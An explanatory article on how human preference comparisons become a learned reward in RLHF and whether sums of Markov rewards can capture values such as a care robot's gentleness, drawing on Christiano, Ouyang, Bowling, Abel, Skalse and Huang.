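# When a learned reward is an adequate stand-in for what a person values

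## How preferences become a reward, and a reward becomes behaviour

Preference learning gives a machine-learning system a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People look at pairs of behaviours and pick the one they like better. Engineers fit a mathematical function to those picks, so that it gives high scores to the behaviours people tend to choose, and then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. When the training step is reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score), researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as the standard framework for aligning large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with human preferences.

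The person's wishes reach the system only through the fitted function. Training raises the function's output, and whether this also gives the person more of what they care about depends on how well the function represents what they care about. Suppose a person wants a care robot to get their arm clean and to wash it gently. They compare recordings of washes, a model fitted to their comparisons scores each wash, and training adjusts the robot's movements to raise the score. The preference for gentleness can be lost at any of these steps.

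### Reward, return and policy

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as $R(s, a, s')$: the system is in state $s$ (where the arm and the cloth are, say), takes action $a$, and ends up in state $s'$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with later rewards counting for less:

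$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action available in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. With language models, engineers usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action with a single reward, so reward and return are the same.

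A true reward would score behaviour exactly as the person values it. Its existence is a working assumption, and a person may have no such reward. The learned reward is the function that engineers fit to human judgements, and the reward model is the trained network that computes it. The learned reward is a proxy reward because training optimises it in place of the true one. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF don't always distinguish the two meanings.

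### From comparisons to a learned reward

Why not just ask people for a score? Researchers tried, and people turned out to be bad at it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran into the same difficulty with text. But a comparison carries no number, so something has to connect choices to rewards. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$ as

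$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r(A)$ is the total reward of $A$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If it is zero, the model predicts a coin flip. If wash $A$ has a reward of 3 and wash $B$ a reward of 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

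Fitting runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the engineers start with a neural network that produces arbitrary numbers and adjust it until the choices people actually made look probable. The quantity they minimise is the loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the formula above. In the washing example, if the person picks $A$, as the model expected, the loss is 0.31. If they pick $B$, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment narrows the gap between the two rewards or reverses it. Over many such choices the fit settles where the predicted frequencies match the observed ones: a person who picks $A$ 73 times in 100 pulls the difference towards 1.

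Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, because adding 100 to every reward changes no predicted choice. A learned reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and engineers fix the zero point by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the scale so that responses written by people averaged zero. The size of a difference depends on how consistently people choose. If everybody always picks $A$, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one behaviour is far better.

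### From the learned reward to a policy

With the reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to get as much reward as possible. In practice engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average, over responses produced by $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. If training has changed nothing, it is zero. A response that training has made ten times as probable receives a penalty of $\beta \times \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore sets how much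 extra reward is needed to justify a given change in behaviour, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from $\pi_0$ for small gains in reward.

The penalty is used mainly because the reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour very different from its training data, which came mostly from policies near the starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries, states that one of the penalty's two purposes is to keep the policy from drifting to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Without some such limit, training can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising but behaviour no longer improves.

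Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep text coherent and on topic when they trained a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The people comparing the continuations judged style, so the learned reward captured only part of what anyone wanted from the prose. The base policy already wrote coherent text, and the penalty preserved that coherence. When a system trained this way behaves well, the reason may partly be the policy it started from.

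### The backflip, and the move to language models

Researchers had been learning rewards from human comparisons for years before 2017, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this to deep neural networks. Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify as a reward. The reward has to be a function of what the simulator reports, such as heights, angles and speeds, and its writer must decide how much rotation is worth how much height. The team did write one by hand, which took two hours according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post published alongside the work. The paper therefore slightly overstates the difficulty when it calls it unclear how one would engineer such a reward by hand. The formula multiplied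 the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grew with height and, slightly, with two other quantities. The robot did flip, but the post calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from human feedback.

In the learned version, the robot began by moving at random. Every so often the software showed a person two clips, each a second or two long, and the person chose one, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The reward model was an ensemble of several networks fitted to different samples of the comparisons, and the software asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. The researchers reported that choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. Meanwhile, the policy kept training on the current reward, so the person was soon comparing better attempts. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and about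 70 hours of simulated experience, the robot had learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

The backflip is only suggestive evidence, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and tested the result only by looking at it. Their eight benchmark tasks in simulated robotics are easier to assess, because each had a known reward that they could hide during training and use for scoring afterwards. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies came close to those trained on the real reward. Most of the comparisons came from contractors, who had written instructions. For a walking robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The goal was therefore already a simple rule before the experiment began. The results are good evidence that comparisons can transmit such a goal through a learned reward into behaviour, but the paper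 has little evidence beyond the backflip on whether they can transmit a goal that the judges could never have put into two sentences.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in the style experiment described above. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and after training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The team also used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise, but these mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* returned to that task in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to instructions of every kind, producing InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chatbots. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, on responses that people had written. Labellers then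 ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt (nine responses yield 36 pairs), and a reward model was trained on the pairs. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model. Labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

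Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the result is aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The method now has many variants. Direct preference optimisation, for example, fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, and other methods replace the human judge with an AI system or an automatic check. Liu and colleagues still treat the version with a separate reward model as the foundation for these, and that version makes it easiest to see the question of whether the reward is an adequate stand-in for what a person values.

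### A functional reward can leave out manner

To ask whether the care robot is gentle, one needs something to measure. Suppose the washing hand has a sensor that reports the contact force on the arm, $f_t$, in newtons, at each time step $t$. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define impact as the increase in force from one step to the next:

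$$m_t = \max(0,\; f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

If the force holds steady or falls, impact is zero. For example, a robot may have to push a heavy object with 20 newtons. Going from zero to that force in a fraction of a second is more likely to break something than building up to it over several seconds.

Now compare two strokes of the cloth, both of which end at 6 newtons.

| Stroke | Force at successive steps (N) | Largest impact (N) | Sum of impacts (N) |
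|---|---|---|---|
| Jab | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Smooth | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 6 |

The largest impact clearly distinguishes the strokes, but the plain sum doesn't distinguish them at all, which suggests that adding up numbers step by step is a limited way to describe conduct. Gentleness also involves more than low impact. A hard, steady grip has zero impact once it is in place, and Huang and colleagues name total force as another quantity one might want to keep low.

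In their experiments, a simulated five-fingered hand received a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force, and nothing otherwise. Policies trained on that reward alone learned the task quickly, but they pressed with high impact. The reward was enough to teach the task, but it didn't cover how the hand should press, so a slow press earned no more credit than a jab. Discounting makes this worse because earlier rewards count for more, and a jab earns its reward sooner. A care robot rewarded only for clean skin can likewise hurt people while washing their arms reliably and passing every check that the washing was done.

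Hopper's flip is a milder case of the same problem. The hand-written reward produced a backflip, but not a graceful one, and human comparisons did better. But people can reward how a task is done only to the extent that they can perceive it. The standard versions of the simulated robotics tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque directly. Someone comparing silent videos of arm-washing is not much better placed to judge contact force, which the person being washed would feel at once.

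### Three standards of adequacy

Whether a learned reward is good enough depends on what one asks of it, and the literature holds at least three different standards.

The strictest standard requires the learned reward to rank any two stretches of behaviour as the person does, giving a higher return to the one they value more and equal returns if they are indifferent. This covers bad behaviour as well as good, so the reward has to be right about whether a rough wash is worse than no wash. Its numbers don't have to match those of the true reward. In the idealised case that Skalse and colleagues analyse, with unlimited comparisons that exactly reflect the true return, a learner ends up with a reward that meets this standard.

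One can ask instead only for the same best behaviour. Here the policies that are optimal under the learned reward must also be optimal under the true one, and mistakes further down the order don't count. As Skalse and colleagues put it, if the purpose of learning a reward is to compute an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. The care robot's reward could confuse a rough wash with no wash and still pass, so long as a thorough, gentle wash comes out on top. (Where chance plays a part, even a perfect ranking of individual outcomes may not secure this, because the best policy then also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.)

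Neither standard covers training, and real training stops well short of the optimum. A reward meets the last standard if a given amount of training on it produces a policy that is good enough as judged by the true reward. Whether it does depends on the base policy, the penalty and the training time as well as the reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse how long the average true reward takes to rise by a set amount. They prove that a reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A flawed reward can also meet this standard. Its highest-scoring behaviour might be absurd, but the policy may pass through gentle, thorough washing on the way there. If the engineers stop training at that point, the person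 gets a good wash.

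## What a sum of rewards can and cannot express

Asking whether a learned reward matches the true one assumes that a true one exists. But a person's wishes about a wash may not be expressible as a sum of numbers, one for each step. If they aren't, collecting more comparisons won't help, because there is no true reward of that form to learn.

### The reward hypothesis and the case for it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, claimed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

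*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve the maximisation of reward. That is mainly a thesis about where intelligence comes from, and it could be false even if every goal could be expressed as a reward. But the paper also claimed that a single signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse attitudes. The critical reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes this claim.

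The best argument for the hypothesis comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, they have a utility function. This assigns a number $u(h)$ to each history $h$, a complete record of what happened, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a utility converts directly into rewards. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, let the reward be the change in utility:

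$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Suppose the utility of a wash starts at 0 and is 2, 1 and 4 after its three steps. If the reward for each step is the change in utility, the rewards are 2, −1 and 3, and they add up to 4, the utility of the whole wash. So any preference with a utility function can be written as a sum of rewards, provided that the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it.

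Standard reinforcement learning doesn't allow that. It uses a Markov reward, such as the $R(s, a, s')$ introduced earlier, which depends only on the current step. The reward for a stroke of the cloth can depend on where the arm is and how the force changes, but not on what happened five minutes ago unless the state includes a record of it.

### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a preference must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, such as a light wash for certain against a 90% chance of a thorough wash and a 10% chance of none. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

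- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They cannot regard the two as incomparable.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: a person who prefers $A$ to $B$ still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting $C$ instead.
- Continuity: if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ better than $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
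- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The fifth is new, and it makes the reward Markov. Preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

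$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$. The value of a wash is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying the formula again to the rest, and so on to the end, gives the return defined earlier, except that the discount may now vary from step to step.

To derive the formula from the axioms, we set the utility of the empty history to zero, so $u(h)$ is the difference in utility between $h$ and the empty history. By the fifth axiom, putting $t$ in front of both multiplies this difference by $\gamma(t)$, so $u(t \cdot h) - u(t) = \gamma(t)u(h)$. Calling $u(t)$ the reward for $t$ gives the formula.

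*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the theorem as having settled the reward hypothesis. The theorem does settle the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but not whether a given person's wishes meet them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate.

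### A wash judged by its worst moment

A preference for gentleness can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the person judges a wash only by its largest impact, so that its utility is minus that impact. This preference is clear, and it can satisfy the first four axioms. Take three washes whose largest impacts are 1, 2 and 4, and add a step with an impact of 3 to the start of each.

| Largest impact in the wash | Utility of the wash | Utility with an impact of 3 first |
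|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 |

If a Markov reward could express this, some $r$ and $\gamma$ for the added step would satisfy three equations:

$$-3 = r - \gamma, \qquad -3 = r - 2\gamma, \qquad -4 = r - 4\gamma$$

The first two give $\gamma = 0$ and therefore $r = -3$. The third then becomes $-4 = -3$.

Rescaling the utilities doesn't help. After the jolt of 3, the person no longer cares whether the rest of the wash peaks at 1 or at 2. A Markov reward can reproduce that indifference only by giving no weight to anything after the jolt, including a later jolt of 4, which the person would care about.

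An engineer who wants to discourage jolts might still use a sum, penalising the square of each impact so that large ones count disproportionately more. A wash with a single jolt of 5 gets a penalty of 25, while a wash with twelve rises of 2 gets a penalty of 48. The wash with the jolt therefore scores better, although the person would choose the other one, and training on this reward would push the robot towards jolting.

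Cubing the impacts puts this pair in the right order (125 against 96), but sixteen rises of 2 then add up to 128, which is more than 125. If the length of a wash is limited, a high enough power will separate any two peaks, but the penalties can become very large. To penalize a single impact of 2.1 more than a thousand impacts of 2.0, the power has to be about 142, and the penalty for that one impact then has 46 digits.

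A better repair is to add one number to the state: $M_t$, the largest impact before the current step. The reward then penalises only increases in it:

$$r_t = -\max(0,\; m_t - M_t)$$

With impacts of 3, 1 and 4, the running peak goes to 3, stays at 3 and rises to 4. The penalties are 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4, the largest impact. This is the change-in-utility construction, except that it tracks only the running peak instead of the whole history. The penalties add up to the largest impact only without discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, a jolt of 5 that comes ten steps into an otherwise smooth wash adds a penalty of about 1.7, so the robot would reduce its total penalty by delaying its jolts.

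Under the repaired reward, once the robot has delivered a jolt of 5, further jolts of up to 5 add no penalty, which the person might not have thought about. Someone who objects to that doesn't judge washes purely by their worst moment, and needs a reward that also counts the other jolts.

### "Never" as a price

People often state safety wishes as rules, such as "never injure me". In a sum of rewards, "never" is usually translated into a large penalty. Suppose the penalty for an injury is 1,000, and the robot has a quicker way of washing that adds a 0.1% risk of injury. The expected penalty is $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$, so the quicker way scores higher overall whenever it gains more than 1 elsewhere. That gain can come from something unimportant, such as an extra 0.01 at each of 200 steps, which adds up to 2.

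Raising the penalty to a million only moves the threshold. A one-in-a-million risk of injury is then worth taking for any gain above 1. An infinite penalty isn't a real number, and it would be useless. Every policy with any chance of injury would have an expected return of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk would look no better than an even chance.

The continuity axiom requires that if a person prefers a clean arm to no wash, and no wash to an injury, there is some nonzero risk of injury at which they are indifferent between washing and not washing. A person who would accept no risk of injury for any gain violates the axiom. Representing their preferences requires an ordered list of utilities, with options compared on injury first and on cleanliness only to break ties.

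Still, "I would never risk it" is an odd rule to build into a robot. Every wash carries some risk, so a robot that followed the ordered list would not wash at all if that were even slightly safer. Most people who say "never" probably mean that the loss should carry a very large penalty, which a sum can express. That penalty is hard to set because it has to be right for every risk and gain the robot will meet.

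Engineers can avoid deciding how much cleanliness is worth a given risk of injury by setting a limit, such as requiring the system to get the arm as clean as possible while keeping the chance of injury at or below 1%. The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the system maximises the expected sum of one reward subject to limits on the expected sums of others. Bowling and colleagues show with a small two-action example that such objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

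The same thing can happen with washes. Suppose a scrub yields a cleanliness of 10 with a 2% risk of injury, while a wipe yields 6 with no risk. If the risk limit is 1%, the wipe is the better choice. But if a coin flip decides whether there will be a wash, the scrub's overall risk falls to 1%, which is allowed, and its expected cleanliness is 5 against the wipe's 3, so the scrub is now the better choice. Adding the same chance of "no wash" to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Continuity fails at the limit itself. A wash with a risk of exactly 1% is acceptable, but mixing in any chance of a riskier one makes the gamble unacceptable, so the preference changes without passing through a break-even point.

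In the coin example the axiom seems right and the constraint wrong. Once the scrub starts, the person faces a 2% risk, whatever would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar principle, that good behaviour after some history shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. A limit may still be the more practical instruction, since people can agree on 1% more easily than on how much cleanliness is worth an injury.

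### Finding a reward for a given task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express in small environments whose workings are fully known. They considered three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which should all score equally well and better than every other policy. The second is an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is an ordering of fixed-length stretches of behaviour, which is close to what people supply when they compare recordings. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

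Some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards because they concern situations that never arise. Imagine two robots that wash a person's arm identically and never make it bleed. One would stop if the arm bled, the other would carry on, and the person prefers the first. Both robots collect the same rewards, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two policies with the same outcomes are equally good. That assumption is a real limitation for anyone who cares what a robot would do in an emergency.

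A Markov reward can't express some other tasks because whether an action is right depends on the other actions taken. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position. Similarly, a person might want every stroke of the cloth to go towards the shoulder, or every stroke to go towards the wrist. If both of these washes are optimal under a Markov reward, both directions must be equally good at every point on the arm, so a wash that keeps switching direction is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of failure to the fifth axiom. Adding the direction of the last stroke to the state removes the problem.

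Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then requires all acceptable policies to have the same return, which must exceed the return of every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action by a margin of at least $\epsilon$. It makes $\epsilon$ as large as possible using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the resulting reward expresses the task; otherwise no Markov reward does.

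They tested randomly chosen sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks aren't limited to hand-built examples, although a random set of policies isn't much like anything a person would ask for.

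The method needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. With three actions, four states allow 81 deterministic policies, but twenty states allow about 3.5 billion. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, which matters for a robot that visits many homes.

Preference learning doesn't need a model or a list, but it never returns the answer "no such reward exists", because fitting always produces some function. If the comparisons follow a pattern that no Markov reward can reproduce, the leftover errors look much like inconsistent labelling, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

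### Several objectives, risk, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies as the person does, including the imperfect ones that training produces. This is more demanding than requiring only that a particular policy be optimal. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal.

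Suppose a robot has separate rewards for cleanliness and gentleness. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on both only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the two. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out putting one objective strictly before the other, ranking policies by the objective they do worst on, counting how many targets they meet, and maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

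Ranking by the weakest objective shows why weights aren't enough. A rough wash scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for gentleness, a timid one 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 and 4. The balanced wash has the best weak point. But if cleanliness has weight $w$ and gentleness $1 - w$, the three totals are $10w$, $10(1 - w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights puts the balanced wash on top. (The rule has a trap of its own. Skalse and Abate apply it to expected totals, and a robot that chose between rough and timid washes by coin flip would average 5 on both counts and beat the balanced wash.)

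Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious person may well prefer the guaranteed 5. Economists describe such caution with a function that flattens as the total rises. With square roots, for instance, the guaranteed 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that an engineer cannot, in general, choose a new Markov reward whose return is the square root of the old return. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, and the discount rate is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk-averse utilities is therefore false for Markov rewards on a fixed state. A suitable reward may exist in a particular environment, where many trajectories cannot occur,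 but it is specific to that environment.

Modal tasks, as Skalse and Abate call them, are the most interesting class for a care robot. They concern what is possible as well as what happens, as in "I must always be able to pull my arm away." The person may never pull away, so a record of events can be the same whether or not they could have. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward expresses a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward does so across all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. Writing the reward for one environment means identifying every state from which the arm can come free, which takes detailed knowledge of the robot's grip and the person's strength.

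Formal logic can express the distinction more directly. Linear temporal logic is a language for describing a sequence of events, using terms such as "always" and "eventually". It can express that the contact force never exceeds 10 newtons, but not that the person could have left. Computation tree logic describes branching possible futures, so it can express many statements of the second kind. Skalse and Abate also see a safety benefit in modal instructions, because a robot trained in a simulator that underestimates some danger is safer if it avoids states from which harm is close, rather than only harm itself.

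### What a richer state costs

Many of these results can be answered by adding the missing information to the state. Recording a running peak dealt with the worst moment, and recording the last stroke's direction dealt with consistency. Risk aversion can be handled the same way if the state records the total so far and the reward is the change in that total's square root. On that reading, Silver and colleagues were right.

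Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, make the idea systematic. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives a formal definition. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. At each step, a labelling function identifies which of a few listed events have occurred, and the machine updates its internal state and gives a reward according to fixed rules. For the wash, a machine could start in a state called "smooth", then switch permanently to "jolted" and give a single penalty of 10 the first time an impact exceeds 3 newtons. Tracking the highest impact so far takes one internal state for each level of impact worth distinguishing. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards, because each rule gives a fixed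 number, and extends them to allow random rewards.

The policy needs access to this memory as well. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. With a strong enough penalty on variance, the best choice is whichever action brings the total to 1, and a policy can't reliably make that choice without access to the first reward.

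Some of the failures remain however much memory is added. A limit on the chance of injury concerns all the ways a wash might go, and the record of one wash doesn't contain that chance. Someone who accepts no risk has no break-even point, and more memory won't create one. The state can include whether the person is able to pull away only if there is a way to determine that.

When memory helps, the number of states it adds depends on how much of the past must be kept. With ten levels of force and a hundred steps, there are $10^{100}$ possible force records, whereas tracking only the peak so far multiplies the number of states by ten. Because there are so many possible full histories, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on them are a reasonable target for learning. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from axioms for preferences over full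 histories and uses them as the basis for reducing the state. But the simple repairs above were available only because the example stipulated how the person judges a wash, and engineers turn to preference learning when they don't know that.

The comparisons must also contain the relevant information. A short clip like those in the backflip experiment cannot show whether a jolt is the worst of a twenty-minute wash. People would have to compare whole washes, and watching two in full takes forty minutes. At that rate, the backflip experiment's 900 comparisons would have taken 600 hours instead of less than one.

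Language models are better placed in this respect, because the reward model usually scores a whole response at once and can in principle penalise the single worst sentence. But one number for the whole response doesn't indicate which part earned it. Step-by-step rewards are popular largely because they make learning easier, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards has had more to do with such computational advantages than with what rewards can express.

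The impossibility results concern exact agreement, so an approximate reward may still be good enough. For example, a sum that misranks a few rare washes could still train a gentle robot. Skalse and Abate ask how much one can lose, in the worst case, by approximating an inexpressible task with a Markov reward, but they do not answer the question.

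## Whether a learned reward captures gentleness and other matters of manner

An approximate reward can still train a gentle robot, as long as gentle washes reliably score higher than rough ones. Roboticists have tried to achieve this by writing formulas for gentle contact and by asking people to compare behaviours. The formulas show how many decisions it takes to turn the word "gently" into a number.

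### Writing a penalty for jolts

Huang and colleagues considered simpler safeguards before deciding to penalize impact, which they define as the rise in force from one step to the next. Capping the strength of the motors fails for tasks that need a brief large force, such as hammering a nail, because a cap high enough to allow that force allows it all the time. Limiting the total impact requires knowing in advance the least impact with which the task can be done. So they subtracted a penalty for impact from the task reward, and then had to choose the penalty's shape.

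The shape matters a great deal. A plain sum of impacts, as noted earlier, gives a gradual rise no more credit than a jab. If the penalty is the square of each impact, reaching 20 newtons costs 400 in one step and 40 in ten equal steps of 2. Huang and colleagues used something in between, which multiplies each impact $m$ by a weight that climbs from almost 0 to almost 1:

$$\text{penalty} = m \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(m - 2)}}$$

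An impact of 2 newtons has a weight of one half.

| Way of reaching 20 N | Sum of impacts | Sum of squares | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rise of 20 | 20 | 400 | 20.0 |
| Four rises of 5 | 20 | 100 | 20.0 |
| Ten rises of 2 | 20 | 40 | 10.0 |
| Twenty rises of 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.4 |

The weighted penalty punishes rises of 2 newtons much more heavily than rises of 1. But above about 4 newtons the weight is practically 1, so the penalty is again a plain sum, and one blow of 20 newtons gets the same penalty as four of 5. That may be fine if the blows land on a block, but a person hit on the arm would probably not consider them equal.

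Huang and colleagues write that the weight would ideally be the probability that an impact of a given size does damage, learned from cases of actual damage. They didn't have enough such data, so they picked a curve and its settings by hand. For a care robot, the equivalent would be the probability that a given jolt hurts the particular person in its care.

### A sensible penalty that taught the hand not to touch

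The simulated hand still earned its reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. With one force sensor and no discounting, a jab straight to 5 newtons now scores about −4. A gentle press, made in five rises of 1 newton, loses 0.6 in total and scores 0.4. Never touching the block scores 0, so the gentle press ranks first and the jab last, which is the order one would want.

Policies trained on this reward learned to avoid all contact. Early in training the hand moves more or less at random, and it bumps into the block many times before it presses hard enough to earn any reward. Nearly every contact scores below zero, so the policy shifts towards not touching and never learns to press gently. Penalties on manner tend to cause this because they usually take effect long before the task reward does.

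The researchers' remedy was a bonus for curiosity, paid when something happens that a learned model predicted badly. A general version, based on predicting the hand's movements and touch sensations, didn't help much: the hand tried out unusual postures but still touched little. The version that worked was about the penalty itself. Five neural networks learned to predict the penalty from the current state and action, and the hand earned a bonus when the actual penalty was surprising. Penalty and bonus together come to

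$$a \cdot (\text{surprise}) \;-\; (1 - a) \cdot (\text{penalty})$$

where $a$ is close to 1 for mild penalties and close to 0 for severe ones. Light contact therefore pays while it is still unfamiliar, and hard contact costs as much as before. The engineer chooses where $a$ falls off, and tolerating larger penalties makes the task easier to learn at the price of higher impacts on average.

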